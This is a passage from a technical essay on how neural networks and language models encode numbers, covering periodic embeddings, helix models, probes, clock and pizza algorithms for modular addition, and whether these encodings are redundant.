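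The division of computation between attention and MLPs varies by model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs in GPT-J are mainly responsible for producing the answer, including its periodic parts.

The number embeddings of pretrained GPT-2-XL contain strong waves of period 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on addition alone, these waves did not appear. Accuracy stopped at 94.4%, and many answers were off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it started with the pretrained model's embeddings. The embeddings may also have helped in other ways, but off-by-one errors would be expected from a model that encodes only rough magnitudes.

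A strong wave in the embeddings doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Fu and colleagues, who include several authors of the earlier study, proved that a wave with period T or one of its fractions is necessary for a linear probe to read the remainder, but not sufficient. Their proof uses an encoding that can be written for T = 10 as

e(n) = Ar + Bm

where r is the last digit and m the number of tens. Whatever the value of B, the embeddings contain an equally strong wave of period 10. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit cluster together. If A and B are both 1, then 47, 38 and 29 all land on 11 and the last digit is lost.

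Fu and colleagues found something similar in practice when they trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the same text as their transformer. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger wave of period 10, but linear probes could not read any remainder from them, because numbers with the same remainder differed too much in other respects. Even the frequencies of numbers in the text, with no model involved, show waves of these periods. Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments are therefore better evidence that a model uses periodic encodings than the waves in its embeddings are.

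### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined a line and several circles in one formula. They model the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

where C is a matrix that assigns each term a direction. With a single circle, the vector traces a helix: it goes round while it moves steadily along the line. They use the same name for the version with four circles, of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, which describes a number with nine values. In a blog post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni explains that it is not clear how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone, which is why they added the line.

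Their transplant experiments, in which the helix recovered most of what GPT-J uses for addition, included several checks. The helix scored 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the vectors' nine strongest principal components, even though those components capture more of the variation. It also worked for numbers that the researchers had left out when fitting it. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

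The helix describes the vectors less completely on other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65. The components also did better on division by 5 and on a simple equation, so the vectors contain some structure that the helix misses. In Llama 3.1 8B, a helix for the sum fitted the vector at the end of the prompt less well than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses additional methods.

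Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the line was enough for addition without the circles. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, added numbers using their positions on it, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 over this range. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the circles as a "built-in redundancy" against such errors. But the circles supply information that the line lacks, so the line and circles, like the two signals in 36 + 59, aren't redundant in the stricter sense.

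### Probes with the right shape

A probe can detect only the kinds of pattern its formula can express. A linear probe for a number's value computes a weighted sum that has to rise as the number grows. The coordinates of a circle of period 10 rise and fall ten times between 0 and 99, so no weighted sum of them rises steadily. Training therefore gives almost no weight to these coordinates, which encode the last digit.

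The training target can add to the problem. Zhu and colleagues' probes were trained to predict log₂ n, and for a number just above a million, changing n by one changes log₂ n by about a millionth. Getting the last digit wrong therefore barely increases the training loss, which may be why their more flexible probes did no better.

Kadlčík and colleagues avoided both problems by making the probe choose among candidates. Their sine-wave probe compares an embedding with a table that describes each number from 0 to 999 by its position on many waves, and selects the closest match. A model has only one embedding per number, so they tested the probe on numbers left out of its training. It identified them almost without error in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, which range from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with OLMo 2 32B an exception. When they shuffled the embeddings or replaced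 them with random vectors, accuracy fell to zero.

Probes that assumed a linear, logarithmic or binary encoding did worse on the same embeddings. This comparison is better controlled than one with Zhu and colleagues' results, which concern longer numbers in later layers. It shows that at least part of the imprecision in earlier studies came from the encoding that the probes assumed.

The few embeddings that the probe misread may matter for arithmetic. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, these were the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted them to fit the wave pattern of the others, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions that involved these numbers, but only from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. This is a small test, with four numbers in one model, but the drop in errors is what one would expect if the model relies on the pattern.

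### Agreement across models and layers

Models from different developers learn very similar patterns. Štefánik and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the same three families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. The number 63 is somewhat arbitrary, because they chose the largest cut-off that gave perfect agreement. Still, the embeddings of other word pieces that the models share did not agree in this way. Distances between number embeddings were also more alike across models than distances between the embeddings of random word pieces, though the Phi models matched the others less closely.

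Štefánik and colleagues then looked beyond the embeddings, at numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical questions. Their stricter probe requires each feature to follow a single sine wave, with a learned frequency, amplitude and phase. At most layers, it identified more than 90% of numbers it hadn't encountered in training. Yuchi and colleagues' linear probe had a median error of 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The texts and types of number differ, so the gap isn't only due to the probe, but such exact readings are hard to reconcile with the view that the vectors contain only rough magnitudes.

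A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the other middle layers. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one, it decoded numbers from the omitted layer with almost perfect accuracy in most cases where that was a middle layer. Transfer to the first and last layers was poorer, and number information there seems to be spread over more features. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency between layers mainly to the residual stream, which each layer adds to without erasing. This makes agreement between layers less surprising than agreement between models.

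The probes' training text also mattered. Probes trained on ordinary text worked on both ordinary text and arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. This fits Yuchi and colleagues' warning that probes can overfit to one prompt format.

When a number spans several tokens, the vector at the last token also contains information about the earlier pieces, but this information is limited. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe recovered the preceding piece almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell rapidly for numbers longer than three tokens, or about nine digits. It could hardly recover the piece five tokens back. A model may still reach such pieces by attending to the earlier tokens, so this is a limit on what one vector contains rather than on what the model can use.

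When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues also moved its vector towards one that their probe would decode as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. The method isn't a practical repair, because they already knew the answers and chose the best strength for each layer. But it shows that later layers respond to vectors built to fit the periodic pattern.

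### Digits, remainders or a helix?

Digit circles, remainder circles and the helix largely describe the same structure in the units place. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. An encoding of the last digit therefore produces waves at these periods, and circles of period 2, 5 and 10 together encode the last digit.

The strengths of the waves still narrow down the possibilities. If a model simply had a separate direction for each of the ten digits, all five waves would be equally strong, but Zhou and colleagues report no strong wave of period 3.33. A single circle of period 10 can't explain why Fu and colleagues' linear probe could tell odd digits from even ones almost perfectly. Odd and even digits alternate around the circle, so no straight cut through it separates them, and the embeddings must have some other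 direction that does.

The accounts make different predictions about the tens place. On a circle for the tens digit, the numbers 40 to 49 share one point and 50 jumps to the next, whereas on a circle of period 100 each number lies a little further around than the last, so 49 is next to 50. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers below 100 that don't end in 3, then placed 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 on it. Each landed roughly where a smooth circle predicts, with 93 between 89 and 95.

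Levy and Geva's results don't show whether Llama 3 8B encodes the tens digit itself or the number's remainder modulo 100. They averaged all numbers with the same tens digit before plotting the circle, so the plot can't show whether those numbers have different positions on it. Their flip intervention doesn't distinguish the two encodings either, because adding 5 to the tens digit modulo 10 and moving halfway around a circle of period 100 both turn 375 into 325.

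Unlike the other accounts, the helix includes a line, but the line is hard to isolate for numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it points in a similar direction to one coordinate of the circle of period 100. A wider range of numbers would separate the two more clearly, but GPT-J's vectors jump at 100, where a single line stops fitting them.

Experiments with other number bases give some support to the idea that models encode separate remainders. Fu and colleagues trained small transformers only on six-digit addition. Probes could read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but they stayed at chance in base 16. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into smaller coprime factors, as the Chinese remainder theorem requires, and 16 does not. If the models simply encoded digits, the probes should have worked as well in base 16 as in the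 other bases. Models trained on text may behave differently, since they encounter written digits in many contexts besides addition.

A variant of Levy and Geva's edit could test whether a language model uses separate remainders. Changing a last digit from 7 to 2 means flipping the circle of period 10 and changing odd to even, while leaving the circle of period 5 unchanged. Levy and Geva flipped only the circle of period 10, so any separate signal for odd numbers would have stayed in place. If the three circles had equal weight, the best match for the edited vector would then be a number ending in 1 or 3 rather than 2. Their factor of 19 should have overcome this conflict, so the conflict is unlikely to be the whole reason exact results were rare. But if flipping both signals at their normal strength produced the intended digit much more often than flipping either alone, that would be good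 evidence for separate remainders.

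## Redundancy defined, and shown in small networks

Redundancy, or holding more information about a number than is needed to recover it, can take at least four forms:

- Repeated copies represent the same quantity several times, each with its own noise.
- Overlapping encodings represent different quantities that share some information. A number's last digit already settles whether it is odd, so a separate signal for odd numbers partly repeats it.
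- Spare remainders are remainders beyond those needed to single out a number within the range in use.
- Backup components contribute little while the rest of the network works normally, and contribute more when another component fails.

Complementary parts, such as the two signals in 36 + 59, are not redundant, because the model needs each of them.

For exact signals, one can measure the surplus in bits. If H(i) is the information in part i and H(all) the information in all the parts together, the surplus is

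R = Σᵢ H(i) − H(all)

A random digit contains log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information. Its remainder modulo 2 contains 1 bit and its remainder modulo 5 contains the other 2.32 bits, so the two are purely complementary and R is zero. If a model also represents the remainder modulo 10, the three remainders contain 6.64 bits when counted separately but only 3.32 bits together, so R is 3.32 bits.

This measure doesn't cover backup components, which differ from the others in behaviour rather than content. Removing a component that has a backup has little effect, as with copies and spare remainders, but in this case because the backup then contributes more. Identifying a backup requires measuring its contribution before and after the removal.

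### Why correlated copies help little

Suppose a model holds k copies of a value. Each has noise of variance σ², and the noise of any two copies has correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

(1/k²) · (kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

As k grows, the part with 1/k disappears and ρσ² remains. The typical error of the average, as a multiple of σ, is:

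| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, four copies give most of the possible improvement. In the earlier example of an error of 115 at 5,000, even a correlation of 0.01 would keep the error above 11.5, no matter how many copies the model held.

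Copies inside a network are likely to be correlated because the network computes them from the same embedding. If the embedding of 36 is slightly wrong, every copy contains the same error.

### How spare remainders correct an error

The remainders after division by 2, 3 and 5 identify every number from 0 to 29, since 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The number 23 has remainders 1, 2 and 3. This encoding has no redundancy, so if the remainder for 5 changes from 3 to 4, the remainders identify 29 instead and the error can't be detected.

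Adding the remainders for 7 and 11 makes the error correctable:

| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders of 23 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The same with one error | 1 | 2 | **4** | 2 | 1 |
| Remainders of 29 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Remainders of 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

No number from 0 to 29 matches the corrupted row completely, so the row must contain an error. The number 23 matches it in four places, and every other number matches it in at most three, so choosing the closest match recovers 23.

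This works for any number in the range and any single error. If two numbers had the same remainders for three of the divisors, their difference would be a multiple of the product of those three, which is at least 30. Two different numbers from 0 to 29 therefore differ in at least three of the five remainders. After a single error, the set of remainders differs from the true number's in one place and from any other number's in at least two. If the only spare remainder were the one for 7, the error could be detected but not corrected, because 9, 23 and 29 would each match three of the four remainders.

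If remainders are missing rather than wrong, any three of the five are enough. The redundancy reduces capacity, because the code uses only 30 of the 2,310 possible combinations of the five remainders.

Spare remainders and averaging protect against different kinds of error. Averaging reduces small errors that affect every copy, but one badly wrong copy distorts the result. With spare remainders, one remainder can be wrong by any amount, but the others must be exactly right.

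### Addition on a circle

Researchers can read the whole encoding in small networks trained only on modular addition. Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a small p, researchers can test every possible input and examine every weight.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo p = 113. It eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. A Fourier transform of its embeddings showed only six frequencies with appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used only five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

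At frequency f, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle f times, so the period is 113/f, or about 8.07 for f = 14. Since 113 is prime, each number has its own point on every one of these circles. Without noise, a single circle would therefore identify the number, unlike the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 in language models.

The network adds by rotation. It places a and b at the angles x = 2πfa/p and y = 2πfb/p, then finds the point for their sum with the identities

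cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Let s be the true sum modulo p. To score a candidate answer c, the network takes the dot product of the point for s with the point for c. Both points lie on a circle of radius one, so the product is the cosine of the angle between them. Adding the products for all frequencies gives the same kind of score that predicted errors of 10 in language models, with p/f as the period:

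V(c) = Σ over f of cos(2πf(c − s)/p)

In this sum, every frequency gives its highest score to c = s but also gives high scores to some wrong candidates. Those wrong candidates differ from one frequency to another, so only the right answer gets a high score from all of them.

Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted version of this formula to the network's scores, and it explained 95% of their variation. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. This is strong evidence that the network computes the vote and that the rest of its output is mostly noise.

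### How many frequencies the vote needs

With m frequencies of equal weight, the true answer scores m. The margin depends on the best wrong candidate, and for the five frequencies of the trained network one can work it out by checking all 112 wrong answers:

| Frequencies in the vote | Score of the true answer | Best wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.045 |
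| 14, 35, 41 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| All five | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

One frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the margin is so small that almost any noise would change the result. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 above and 16 below the true one. They nearly match it on frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but they score −0.65 on frequency 52.

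The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. If p is prime and the frequencies are random, then for any fixed wrong candidate, the product f(c − s) is equally likely to leave any non-zero remainder modulo p, so each cosine in the candidate's score is the cosine of a nearly random angle. These cosines have an average close to zero and a variance of about one half. The wrong candidate's score is therefore typically of order √m, while the true answer scores m.

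A standard bound on sums of this kind gives the chance that a particular wrong candidate reaches (1 − δ)m, which would leave a margin of δm or less:

P ≤ exp(−m(1 − δ)²)

There are (p − 1)/2 different wrong scores, because s + d and s − d always tie. The chance that any wrong candidate gets so close is at most the sum of the separate chances. It is no more than one half if

m ≥ ln(p − 1) / (1 − δ)²

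For p = 113 and a margin of a quarter of m, this gives 4.72/0.5625, or 8.4, so nine random frequencies are enough at least half the time. For p of about a million, 25 are enough. The bound is cautious, and some smaller sets also work, including the network's five frequencies.

The number of frequencies must grow with p to keep the margin from shrinking. A classical result on approximating several fractions at once implies that, with m frequencies, some wrong candidate always comes within 2π²m · p^(−2/m) of the winning score. For p = 113, the margin can't exceed 0.0015 with one frequency or 0.35 with two, whichever ones the network learns.

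### Clocks and pizzas

The rotation method became known as the clock algorithm after *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks can use a different method. The paper compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, using p = 59. The clock algorithm requires multiplying values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention makes possible. The network with constant attention instead learned what the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

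In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the points for a and b. The average of two points on a circle lies on the line through the centre at half the sum of their angles, at a distance of |cos(πf(a − b)/p)| from the centre. The MLP then doubles the angle by combining absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting score for a candidate is

|cos(πf(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πf(c − s)/p)

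The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre and barely indicates a direction. On the circle of frequency 17, for example, the factor is only 0.03 when a and b differ by 26. For the same pair, the factors on the network's other two main circles, which have frequencies 3 and 44, are 0.53 and 0.34, so those circles can still supply the answer.

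Zhong and colleagues tested how much the circles depend on each other by keeping only some of them in the embeddings. With a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, but a footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The clock network reached 100% with three circles.

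They describe this as error correction by ensembling, in which several imperfect versions of an algorithm run in parallel. For most sums, the pizza network's circles contain surplus information. But when two numbers are nearly opposite on one circle, that circle contributes almost nothing and the answer depends on the other circles, so a circle that is redundant for one sum can be necessary for another.

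The pizza network also contains three weaker "accompanying" circles, which resemble backups. Each has twice the frequency of one main circle, and its contribution to the score is proportional to

−cos(2πf(a − b)/p) · cos(2πf(c − s)/p)

where f is the main circle's frequency. This contribution is strongest in favour of the right answer when a and b are opposite on the main circle, which is where the main circle is weakest. However, the accompanying circle is also active when the main one works well. When a equals b, it lowers the right answer's score. It evens out the main circle's strength across inputs rather than waiting for a failure, so it isn't a backup in the sense defined here. Its effect is also small. The accompanying circles reach only 16.7% accuracy alone, and adding them to the three main ones raises accuracy from 99.7% to 100%.

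### Approximate remainders across architectures

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the seemingly distinct clock and pizza algorithms both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. They trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer with one to four layers, using many moduli, random seeds and training settings.

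McCracken and colleagues start from individual neurons. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input follows a sine wave in a plus a sine wave of the same frequency in b. If the modulus is 66 and the frequency is 11, the period is exactly 6, so the neuron responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. With a modulus of 67 and the same frequency, the period is about 6.09, so the neuron responds almost identically to 0, 6 and 12, with a small change at each step. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that produce nearly the same response at one frequency an approximate coset. Neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to one such set, and combining several frequencies leaves the one number common to all the sets.

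When the neurons were replaced with fitted waves to check this description, the networks kept 100% accuracy across most training settings. In deeper transformers, the fits after the first layer also needed waves in a + b, because some neurons had already computed the sum.

The description also explains some apparent exceptions. Zhong and colleagues had classified only 34% of their one-layer transformers as circular, and the embeddings of others formed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues found that such curves appear when a plot combines components of different frequencies. In the networks they examined, components of the same frequency formed circles.

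The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem has limits. The exact theorem needs every remainder, but with a prime modulus one wave is enough in principle, and more waves only increase the margin. The networks also did not consistently favour the frequencies that give exact remainders. They did when the modulus was 66, but over 100,000 runs for each modulus, MLPs learned all frequencies about equally often with 91 (7 × 13) and with the prime 89.

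The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in MLPs with moduli up to 4,999 and in transformers up to 4,013. McCracken and colleagues also derived an estimate of how many are needed. Writing q for the desired probability of success, they require

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With q = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln p, which gives five frequencies for p = 113, the number Nanda and colleagues found. But the match depends on the choice of q and δ, and the derivation uses an approximation that McCracken and colleagues themselves call quite bad for some angles. The more cautious bound above requires seven frequencies for the same target.

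MLPs with one hidden layer learned all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus, rather than only a few when each input number had its own input unit instead of a learned embedding. Adding a learned embedding or another layer sharply reduced the number of frequencies learned, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

MLPs tended to avoid frequencies that overlap. With modulus 91, a network that had learned frequency 2 was less likely to have also learned 1 or 4. This may be because, in the cosine vote, a wrong candidate that nearly matches the answer on one frequency also nearly matches it on twice that frequency. Two encodings with much the same errors add little, as with correlated copies. For p = 113, a frequency and its double together give a margin of only 0.008, compared with 0.045 for 14 and 35.

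McCracken and colleagues go further and say that deep networks learn error-correcting codes. Their evidence is that networks with more layers learned fewer frequencies but had lower losses and larger margins. Their explanation is that neurons in the second layer repeat the first layer's computation. By the definitions used here, these neurons would be repeated copies rather than spare remainders. The copies would also be correlated, because the second layer gets its input from the first and inherits its errors. Repeating a computation can enlarge the margin without correcting any errors. Demonstrating error correction would require corrupting a signal in the first layer and showing that later layers restore it.

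### Voting among neurons

The cosine vote describes how frequencies combine, but a network usually has many neurons for each frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how these neurons combine in a 512-neuron network with p = 23. Each number had its own input unit, and the network was trained on all 529 sums. It learned all 11 possible frequencies, with an average of about 47 neurons for each.

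Each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave with some phase φ, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with phase 2φ. He and colleagues analysed the network with x² in place of its actual activation function, ReLU, which changes negative inputs to zero. With ω = 2πf/p, a neuron's contribution to candidate c is then proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(s − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(s + c) + 4φ)]

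Only the first cosine in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and act as noise. The phases are spread evenly around the circle, so these two terms cancel when the network adds up all the neurons of one frequency. He et al. call this majority voting.

Replacing ReLU in the trained network with x² or the absolute value of x left accuracy at 100%, while using x or x³ reduced it to about 4%, or chance. The mechanism therefore depends on the part of the activation function that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which x² captures.

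Even perfect cancellation leaves the factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2), the counterpart of the pizza algorithm's weakness. Expanding it gives

½cos(ω(s − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2b − c))

so the network also gives some support to 2a and 2b. Summed over all frequencies, each cosine is large at one candidate and −½ everywhere else. For 5 + 9 with p = 23, the scores up to a common factor are:

| Candidate | Score |
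|---|---|
| 14, the true sum | 10.5 |
| 10 and 18, the doubles of 5 and 9 | 4.75 |
| Every other number | −1 |

The false peaks are large, but they never exceed the true one.

Neurons that share a frequency are the clearest example of repeated copies in these networks. In the simplified version with x², three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° would cancel both noise terms exactly, but the trained network has about 47 per frequency. The copies aren't freely interchangeable, though, because the noise terms would cancel less well if neurons with similar phases were removed.

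He and colleagues also built predictors by hand to compare more neurons per frequency with more frequencies. Each had 128 neurons of equal strength, divided among different numbers of frequencies:

| Frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The total number of neurons stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. This agrees with the averaging formula, in which extra copies help little if they share the same errors. The phases mattered too. When He and colleagues restricted them to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing. But these predictors were constructed, so the comparison doesn't show what a trained network would do if it lost some of its frequencies.

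### Can a trained network lose a frequency?

Nanda and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, by removing one frequency at a time from their network's final scores. The loss rose clearly when they removed any of the five frequencies the network used, but did not rise when they removed any other. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the five frequencies from the MLP's output, by deleting the ten directions that carry them, the loss rose to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for random guessing.

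They conclude that the five frequencies are necessary components. But a higher loss doesn't mean wrong answers, and they report the loss rather than the accuracy for these single removals. In the idealised vote with equal weights, every set of four still gives the right answer the highest score:

| Frequency removed | Margin | Accuracy with 20° noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | over 99.9% |
| 14 | 1.46 | 99% |
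| 35 | 1.44 | nearly 100% |
| 41 | 0.99 | 97% |
| 42 | 1.10 | 98% |
| 52 | 0.76 | 96% |

If we scale this idealised vote so that its loss with all five frequencies matches the trained network's, removing one frequency raises the loss to between about 0.0002 and 0.01. The loss is then several hundred to about 50,000 times higher, but the right answer still has a probability of about 99% or more. Loss can therefore rise sharply while accuracy stays perfect.

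The last column of the table gives approximate results when noise shifts the reading on each circle independently, typically by 20°. Neighbouring numbers on a circle are only about 3° apart, so a single circle would identify the answer 6% of the time. Five circles together are almost always right, and four are right at least 96% of the time. Four of the five frequencies are therefore unnecessary without noise, but each of them improves accuracy when there is enough noise.

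The frequencies of a clock network are thus most like spare remainders, but the network doesn't identify and discard a faulty one as the code for 23 does. Instead, it adds up the evidence from all of them, and the surplus increases the margin. The pizza network is less redundant because its accuracy depends on having several circles.

McCracken and colleagues deleted an entire group of four neurons from an MLP that had groups of different sizes, and this had little effect on accuracy. They also multiplied the weights of the neurons in a group by random factors, typically changing them by about a fifth, and the loss stayed stable. Both results show that the network tolerates some damage, but the small groups may have contributed little in the first place, so they aren't necessarily backups for the larger ones.

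None of these experiments provides evidence of backup components. Nanda and colleagues removed single frequencies from the final scores, after all computation had finished, so no other part of the network could have responded. Zhong and colleagues removed circles from the embeddings, early enough for later parts to respond, but didn't measure whether the contributions of the remaining circles grew.

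## Evidence of redundancy in pretrained language models

Researchers have to look indirectly for redundancy in pretrained language models. In a small network trained on modular addition, they can list every frequency and delete each one in turn, but they have no such list for a pretrained model because it mixes numbers with everything else it represents.

### Three tests

The most direct test applies Teplica's check on pairs of attention heads to encodings. It removes encodings A and B separately and then together, to see whether removing both lowers the margin by more than the sum of the two separate losses. Accuracy is a poor substitute for the margin because it can suggest redundancy even when the contributions simply add up. If the margin is 5 and each encoding contributes 3, removing either one leaves a margin of 2 and the answer stays right, but removing both leaves −1 and the answer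 is wrong. The model has more evidence than it needs in this case, but A and B may contain quite different information.

Researchers can also test for redundancy by training a probe to read the number from a vector, deleting the directions it uses, and training a new probe on what is left. If the new probe also recovers the number, the vector contains at least two readable encodings. Both probes need to use the same layer, because the residual stream carries its contents forward and probes at different layers may be reading the same encoding.

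The remaining test is whether the two readings fail on the same inputs. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always fail together, in which case the second reading can't compensate for errors in the first. Two probes trained on the same examples can also share mistakes that come from the probes' training rather than from the language model.

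### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of rough estimates combining into a fine one. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, subtract that count from the line width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. None of these quantities is given in the input, since tokens are not labelled with their lengths. Even so, on prose wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

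After the model's second layer, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In those dimensions, the counts follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and the curve looks like a helix from some angles. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a limited range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. For most counts, two features are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, much as errors do on a logarithmic number line.

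The curve is a compromise between resolution and the number of dimensions used. To keep 150 positions well apart on a straight line, the model would need some vectors to be far longer than others, which its normalisation steps make difficult. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve needs only six, but it is still noisy at this early stage. Probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of about five characters. The encoding sharpens over the next few layers.

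Several attention heads build the curve together. At the start of a line, each of the main heads in the first layer attends to the last line break and contributes a fixed estimate of the count. Further along, each head spreads its attention over recent tokens and contributes a larger estimate, adjusted for whether those tokens are long or short. The heads switch at different points in the line. Each gives a coarse estimate, but their sum follows the count. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, which makes the typical error about a third smaller.

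Other heads compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call them boundary heads. Each one rotates the curve of counts so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the head therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the limit is near. One layer has three of these heads, with different offsets:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
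|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Head 0 produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so its output alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The sum of the three outputs forms a two-dimensional curve with the values evenly spaced along it.

In the model's late layers, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the average vectors ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

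Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace at an early layer, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

### Are the heads redundant?

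The three boundary heads are mainly complementary, since head 0 leaves an ambiguity that the others resolve. But their ranges overlap. For example, when 5 to 10 characters remain, the outputs of heads 0 and 2 both change strongly, so they may contain some of the same information. Removing the heads one by one would show how much of this overlap the model can do without, but Gurnee and colleagues did not do this.

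The amount of surplus information also depends on the position in the line. An error of five characters doesn't affect whether the next word fits when 60 characters remain, but it can when only 8 remain. The same set of heads can therefore hold far more information than the model needs at the start of a line and barely enough at the end.

According to a footnote in the study, boundary heads occur at several layers, usually in sets of about three with similar relative offsets. These sets are a better candidate for redundancy. They could be repeated copies, or they could be successive refinements, like the second layer of counting heads, which sharpens the first layer's estimate.

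If the sets are copies, they may still fail together. Gurnee and colleagues found that some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a passage in records of changes to computer code, where it makes sense to restart a count. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the last line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Of the 180 character pairs they tested, most had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code. The disruption was greater when the heads' attention shifted more. Independent copies should compensate for an error in one head, but they don't protect against a string that causes errors in several heads at once.

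### The character count in open models

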